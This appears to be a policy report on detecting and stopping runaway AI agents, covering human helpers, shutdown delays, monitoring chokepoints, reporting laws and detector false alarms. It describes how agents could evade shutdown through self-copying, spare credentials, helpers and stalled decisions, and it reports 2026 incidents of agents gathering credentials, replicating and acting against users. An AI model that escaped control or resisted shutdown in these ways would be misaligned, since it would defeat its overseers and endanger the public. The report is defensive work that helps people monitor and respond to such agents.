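Users have already pressured a company into restoring a model, though only temporarily. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After many users objected, some of whom described the old model as a friend, the company brought it back for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, despite new protests, and said that only about one user in a thousand still chose it on a given day.

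The campaign kept the model available for about six more months. It is a weak guide to how people would respond to a more dangerous AI, because the stakes were low. OpenAI was retiring a product that it could afford to keep running and could shut down at any time. People who campaign for a pleasant chatbot may feel differently about one that has broken into a hospital's computer systems, though they may not believe that it did.

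### People who would do it on purpose

Some people would like AI agents to be independent. In early 2026 a developer launched Automaton, a project to build agents that pay their own costs and copy themselves. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued publicly that this was a bad idea. Another project advertised a hosting network where agents could run and multiply without a central operator, though it may have been a cryptocurrency scam and may never have worked.

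Supporters of self-funding agents report some successes, but a few of these supporters also sell guides to making money this way. The agents that Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs put on the open internet in 2026 all lost money. These projects are better evidence that some people want agents to fund themselves than that the agents can do it.

A willing helper removes many obstacles, because the helper already has a passport, a bank account and a home with electricity. But the helper probably doesn't have the $63,000 a month needed to run a leading open-weight model, so sheltering one would take a rich person or a company. Thousands of people could afford to keep a small model running on a gaming card, though it would have to be good enough to sustain an agent.

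So far, no one is known to have sheltered an AI against the wishes of the people responsible for it. But anyone who did so by running an open-weight model at home would leave few traces, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

### Slowing down the decision

People could help an AI avoid shutdown without hiding a server for it, by keeping others from agreeing that something has gone wrong. Shutdown orders depend on that agreement, and preventing it is easier than winning an argument. Each objection could be reasonable in itself. An engineer could insist that the logs look normal, a manager might ask for a second investigation, or a customer might go to court over lost service.

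OpenAI lost a week this way without any helper, when its responders decided that the alert of 27 June 2026 needed no action. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to set up a copy, so even one day of honest disagreement could give an agent enough time to copy itself if it had somewhere to run the copy.

Firms may also hesitate to stop an AI because they need it. Suppose that stopping an agent would cost a company $1 million in lost business, and that leaving it on might cause $100 million of harm, of which the company would have to pay $10 million. The company would expect to save money by stopping the agent only if it put the chance of harm above 10 per cent. If the lost business is the only cost of stopping, and all the harm is counted, stopping is worthwhile above 1 per cent, so even a well-informed and honest company could act too late.

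Something similar already happens when owners leave leaked keys working because they fear an outage, and an agent that runs a firm's payments would be much harder to replace than a key. The dental practice could go back to paying its suppliers by hand if someone there still remembered how. A bank with thousands of agents probably couldn't make the same change within a few days.

Dependence of this kind was growing by 2025. The UK institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. It found that earlier tools mostly let agents read data, while newer ones increasingly let them carry out transactions. The listings don't show how many firms rely on these tools.

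Governments could be in the same position, and could also worry that a rival would keep its own systems running. This is mostly reasoning from incentives, however. No public record describes a firm or a state that knew it had lost control of an AI but left the system on because it couldn't manage without it. Nobody has measured how long an organisation that depends on agents would take to switch them off, though a company could measure this by trying to switch its own agents off for an afternoon.

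### Why helpers might be a liability

Human helpers could expose an AI because they talk, keep notes, cash cheques and have home addresses. An AI that stayed on a hijacked machine and never contacted anyone would leave only technical traces, while one with ten helpers would have ten possible witnesses. If each helper had an independent 5 per cent chance of being exposed each month, the chance that at least one was exposed in any month would be about 40 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, but each extra helper adds to the risk whatever the real figure is.

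Helpers can also sell what they know. The US government offers up to $5 million for information about North Korea's schemes, more than a thousand times what Phagnasay is known to have earned. An AI that could barely pay for its server would struggle to outbid that. The risk of prison probably deters some people too. The Justice Department had secured eight prison sentences against American laptop farmers in the five months to May 2026.

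Fear can also protect an operation. The FBI says that North Korean workers have paid people to go to the homes of laptop hosts, and to companies that had removed the workers' accounts, to intimidate them. After a visit like that, a person who was willing to talk may keep quiet, and a company may hesitate to close an account.

What an AI loses when one helper is caught depends on what that helper was providing. In the Wangs' case, the arrests closed a set of American addresses, but eight of the people charged alongside them were still at large when the two men went to prison. Similarly, an AI whose helper had only lent it a name would lose an account but could carry on if it had another. But if the AI's only copy was on a computer in the helper's spare room, the AI would stop running when investigators seized that computer.

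## Which points should monitoring watch first?

The best place to start monitoring for a runaway AI is probably inside the companies that develop AI, because a developer can see which credentials its agents use and whether anything is moving its model weights, and can act on what it sees. Accounts with model providers come next, followed by rentals of large servers. Payments and human helpers are better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. This order is a judgement, because nobody has yet had to search for a runaway AI.

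People who fight online crime have faced a similar choice. They look for a chokepoint, a resource that is hard to replace and that few parties control, so cutting it off stops much of the crime. The best-studied example comes from email spam.

### What happened when spammers lost their banks

Around 2010, much spam advertised counterfeit medicines, fake watches and pirated software. To sell them, a spammer needed a web address, a server and a bank that would accept customers' card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) summarises a 2011 study in which Levchenko and colleagues bought the advertised goods and traced which banks took the money. Three banks served the sellers behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. They were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

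The banks mattered because they were hard to replace. A seller could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank might take weeks, and the seller could also forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank had held back to cover refunds.

Drug and software companies soon put this to use. They bought counterfeits of their own products and complained to Visa, which could fine the seller's bank. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years and recorded what happened after each seller's account went out of use. All but a handful of the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what the researchers found when they next tried to buy something.

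| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, after a complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No purchase succeeded again | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove pharmacies to new banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, although that result rests on only 16 accounts. Forum posts support it, with one participant writing that every network selling pirated software had closed.

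The difference probably came from how thoroughly the companies complained. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that one software maker pursued all the sellers at once, and not only over its own products. It also pursued each new account they opened, so a bank that accepted them could expect trouble immediately. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies had more money to adapt. Virus Bulletin had warned in 2011 that closing the three banks would not end spam, and for pharmacies the warning was correct.

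Two lessons carry over to AI. Defenders should target whatever takes longest to replace, and they should target all of it at once and keep doing so.

Much of the rest of the spam case doesn't carry over to AI. Spammers had to collect money from thousands of ordinary shoppers, who mostly wanted to pay by card. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, commented on the Krebs article that sales fell by about 90% when sellers tried other payment methods. A runaway AI would mainly have to pay bills, and a single working account might be enough for that. Spammers also had to advertise, so any researcher could buy pills and trace the payment, but researchers can't place a test order with an AI that is trying to stay unnoticed. Defenders could also fail for a year and learn from it, because another year of spam did little lasting harm.

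AI has no resource as concentrated as those three banks. The best hosted models come closest, since only a few companies offer them. Computing power is less concentrated. The chips that don't belong to the five largest owners could still hold a great many copies of an open-weight model.

### Five tests, applied to six resources

The spam researchers mainly asked whether a resource was necessary and how easily a seller could replace it. Monitoring for a runaway AI needs to consider three more things, because an alert is useful only if it comes in time and somebody can act on it. The questions are:

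1. Would the AI stop, or fail to recover, without this resource?
2. How quickly could it find a substitute?
3. How visible is its use to somebody outside the AI?
4. How early does the AI need it?
5. Can someone act on an alert at a tolerable cost to innocent people?

The table applies these questions to each resource in the three situations from the start of the report. The ratings are judgements based on the costs, tests, incidents and court cases in earlier sections, and another reader could reasonably move several of them up or down a step.

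| Resource | Inside agent | Renting agent | Self-hosting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High. It can run without moving them, but once a copy leaves, the developer can't stop every copy. Few people have an honest reason to move them. | Low. It never holds any. | Low. Many people download open weights for ordinary reasons, and an alert about stolen weights would come too late. |
| Computing power | High. It can't run without the developer's chips, and the developer can compare every job with a list of approved ones. | High at the model provider, which can close the account. Low at the server's host, which sees only a small, ordinary customer. | High for a leading model, which needs at least eight advanced chips. Low for a small model on a gaming card. |
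| Money | Low. It has no bills. | Low. Its bills are small and ordinary. | Medium. Rent of about $2,000 a day leaves a clear record, but mostly after the AI is already running. |
| Credentials | High. Agents gained them early in the 2026 incidents, and the developer can cancel them within minutes. | Medium. It needs access to a model account, and the owner of a stolen key can cancel it. | Medium. It needs an account to get a server, but not many credentials after that. |
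| Persistence | High. Spare accounts and keys can decide whether a shutdown lasts. | Medium. An account with a second provider would protect it, but no single company sees both accounts. | Medium. A second copy elsewhere would protect it well, but this comes late and looks like a new customer. |
| Human helpers | Low. It needs staff only not to object, and watching them would cost a company their trust. | Low. It may need nobody once its accounts are open. | Medium. Somebody may have to sign for the server, and an identity check at the sale is the simplest way to find that person. |

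Most of the high ratings are for the inside agent, even though it is the easiest of the three to stop. The developer can compare what is happening with what it approved, and if it stops a run by mistake, it loses some of its own research time and harms nobody else.

Credentials and model weights are both high priorities for monitoring, for different reasons. A new administrator account that no employee asked for is an early sign and is easy to cancel. A large transfer of weights is a late sign, and the developer may have only minutes or hours to respond. It makes sense for developers to monitor credentials but block transfers of weights unless somebody has approved them, so that stopping a transfer doesn't depend on someone reading an alert in time. If only one of the two could have a good monitor, credentials would be the better choice, because agents in 2026 collected many of them, while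 no developer reported an agent copying out its own weights.

For an agent that rents its computing power, the model provider is the highest-rated point to monitor. The agent's software can move to another server within seconds, and thousands of companies rent out small servers, so monitoring them all would mean monitoring a large part of the internet. Far fewer companies offer a model good enough to keep an agent going, at least for now.

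Where to watch for a self-hosting agent depends on the size of its model. If the agent needs a server that costs $63,000 a month, it will have to deal with a limited number of sellers, each of which could ask who it is. If it can run on a gaming card, none of the six resources gives outsiders a good early warning, and defenders would probably learn about the agent from what it did to other people.

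### Who can see it, and what they must report

No single organisation sees all six resources. The table lists the main parties and their legal duties, with an emphasis on the United States.

| Party | What it can see | What it must do or report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every job, credential and agent on its own systems | Report serious incidents in California and the European Union |
| Model provider | Each customer's account, prompts and replies | Little that is specific to runaway agents, unless it also developed the model |
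| Cloud firm | The customer's name, payments, chips and hours of use | No final US rule on general identity checks, but a new licensing rule covers some very large Chinese users |
| Payment firm | Who pays whom, and how much | Verify customers' identity and report suspicious transactions |
| Host of a small server | The account and the machine's activity | Usually nothing until somebody complains |

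California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, the kind an inside agent would run on.

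However, SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, which makes it better suited to recording harm than to tracking footholds. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. A developer that found 20 unexplained administrator accounts, but no injuries, might conclude that it had nothing to report.

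The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what early monitoring needs. It lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Companies that sign the code agree to make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign.

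Cloud firms have fewer duties. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces the idea to a presidential order of January 2021. The proposal also covers foreign resellers and the use of cloud services to train large AI models. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The president renewed the national emergency behind the proposal in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), so the department still has the legal basis to finalize the rule.

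A newer rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but it has a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says it is meant to stop people from getting round chip export limits by renting the chips in a third country. American export controls had not previously barred data centres from offering such access, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

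Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough to run nearly 40 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro. One escaped copy would need far less. The rule may still help indirectly, because data centres will have to keep better records of who uses how much computing power. It also formally removes an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

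Congress could go further with a bill, described in Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, that would apply export controls to remote access in general. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports giving the government this authority, but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. All these American measures govern *which people* may use the chips. A rule aimed at runaway AI would more likely require every buyer of a large server to name a responsible human the seller could call.

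### What changed after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI announced the most changes. After the breach of Hugging Face, it said it would run code written by its models in more isolated environments and build its networks so that one compromised service could not by itself open a route to the internet. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that involve tools. For its Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools.

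When OpenAI's monitoring software raises an alert, it now pages researchers and security engineers directly. For the most severe alerts, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It hopes software will eventually shut down the most serious cases automatically.

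The 30-minute rule may be the most important of these changes because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop. The previous default let a test continue after the alert of June 2026. Thirty minutes is also a sensible length, since Palisade's agents needed at least that long to set up a copy, even on an easy target.

Tighter monitoring delayed some of OpenAI's work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. That would be a good time to reconsider replication, which the company has not used in release decisions since 2025.

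Anthropic's public response concentrated on searching its own past records and publishing what it found, which helps with footholds that outlive a run.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had to account for an incident of its own. On 1 October it published an update on security changes to its tests and the work that remained, and on 12 October it set out the technical practices it thinks AI developers need most urgently. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra tried to insert harmful code into other people's software without approval more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

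METR wants such lessons to reach people outside the company concerned. It has proposed that developers log all incidents of this kind and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. These researchers would need to run the models involved, read full transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents at large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such a log would record many events below SB 53's thresholds.

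### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a cloud company has a million accounts, and runaway agents control ten of them. The company's detector catches 90 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others, which would be impressive for any security product. It finds nine of the ten, but it also flags about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real.

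If an analyst needs two hours to check each alert, the whole list takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. After the first few hundred false alarms, the analyst may also stop expecting to find anything.

The same detector does much better where bad cases are more common. The table applies it to the invented cloud company and to two sets of real test runs, using the number of harmful runs that Anthropic and AISI reported. The table assumes the detector would be equally accurate in all three settings, which it probably wouldn't be.

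| Where the detector runs | Cases | Bad cases | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's accounts | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Anthropic's test runs | 141,006 | 6 | 5 | 141 | 4% |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 122 | 10 | 9 | About 0.1 | 99% |

In the hacking exercise, an alert would almost always be right, so stopping the run immediately would be reasonable. At the cloud company, immediately stopping every flagged account would cut off 1,000 innocent customers to catch nine agents. This is another reason to start monitoring inside the developers, beginning with their most dangerous tests.

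The cloud company can reduce false alarms by acting only when a second detector, equally accurate and independent of the first, flags the same account. The second detector would flag about eight of the nine real cases (90 per cent) and one of the 1,000 false ones (0.1 per cent). Eight out of nine alerts would then be real, and the analyst would need 18 hours instead of 2,000. However, the company would miss two of the ten agents instead of one.

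The improvement depends heavily on the detectors being independent, meaning that innocent customers who set off the first are no more likely than other innocent customers to set off the second. Real customers don't meet this condition. For example, suppose one detector looks for servers that run constantly and the other for sudden rises in spending. A small AI company that has just launched a product will set off both because of the launch. If a tenth of the innocent customers who set off the first detector also set off the second, 100 false alerts remain instead of one, and only about one alert in 13 is real.

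Two detectors are also less independent when they read the same log, when engineers have tuned them on the same examples, or when the person checking the second signal already knows about the first. The best pairs therefore come from organisations that keep separate records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. A model provider and a cloud firm could compare their suspicions about a customer in the same way, if the law and the customer's contract allowed it.

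Narrowing the search also reduces false alarms. If only 10,000 of the million accounts rent a server large enough for a leading open-weight model, a detector that checks only those accounts will flag about ten innocent customers instead of 1,000. It will miss any agent that uses a smaller server, so narrowing the search is worthwhile only while small models remain poor at keeping an agent running.

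### Objections on privacy and cost

Monitoring may lead to strangers reading the work of those innocent customers. A model provider, for example, can see what people type, including medical questions and business plans. People can accept that runaway AI is dangerous and still object that most of those monitored will have nothing to do with it.

Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* raises the same concern, mentioning civil liberties as an obvious difficulty with blocking payments to spammers' banks. Companies that control a chokepoint may also use it for other purposes. In an NPR report about card companies, Henn (2013) found that MasterCard's rules let it penalise anyone on its network who handled transactions that reflected badly on its brand, and that its officials declined to explain in detail how they decided. A business that lost its AI provider or its servers because of a false alert could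 similarly find that nobody was obliged to tell it why.

Compliance also costs money, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Mondaq warns that the Remote Access Security Act could seriously disrupt cloud companies, which have planned for nearly 20 years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. Strict identity checks would also shut out some honest customers who lack the right identity documents.

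These objections apply most strongly to reading the content of everyone's work, and less to using records that firms already keep. A cloud firm knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer rents and who pays. It could check those records first and look further only after a second signal. Its first step could be a phone call, which would take an innocent customer only a few minutes. Limiting the checks to buyers of large servers would leave nearly everyone else alone.

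Most of the objections to monitoring are weak when a developer monitors its own systems, because the agents in a test have no customers and the company owns the data. Employees may still dislike having their accounts watched, but most firms that handle valuable secrets already monitor employee accounts.

### Guard, watch or prepare?

People who favor monitoring disagree about what deserves the most effort. One group would focus on guarding weights and computing power at AI developers. OpenAI's changes mostly follow this approach, and the incidents of 2026 support it, since all nine came out of tests run by developers or evaluators. The approach also covers the best models, which are the most likely to succeed.

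Its main limitation is that it does nothing about models that anyone can download. Those models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so an unguarded model may be able to do within a year whatever a well-guarded one can do today. The laboratories moved quickly to lock things down after the summer's incidents, but Verma makes the related complaint that nobody can contain or control what they can't see.

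Others would therefore monitor computing power that the developers don't control. This would cover stolen weights, open weights and agents that criminals launch on purpose. But it causes the most false alarms, intrudes most on privacy, and becomes less effective as smaller models improve.

The remaining option is to prioritise planning the response over monitoring. Most of the laws above deal only with reporting, but even a perfect alert doesn't make an organisation safer if nobody there knows who is allowed to act on it. The usual objection is that a response plan is equally useless if nobody notices the AI.

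A company gains more by improving whichever is weaker, its detection or its response. The chance of stopping an AI in time is the chance of noticing the danger multiplied by the chance that the response then works. Suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of noticing and a 30 per cent chance of responding well, which gives 27 per cent overall. Perfect detection would raise this only to 30 per cent, while doubling the chance of a good response would raise it to 54 per cent. OpenAI in June 2026 looked more like this hypothetical company than like one with weak detection, because it had an alert and decided not to act.

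Developers and governments should watch different points first, and recognizing this also resolves much of the dispute. A developer can't watch other companies' servers, and a government can't easily supervise a training run daily. Developers should therefore begin with their own credentials and weights, and governments with identity checks for buyers of large servers, because no developer will do that for them. Both should prepare their response now, since this costs little and is useful wherever the AI turns up. A developer could start by sending its staff a realistic false alert late on a Friday and timing how long they take to stop the run.
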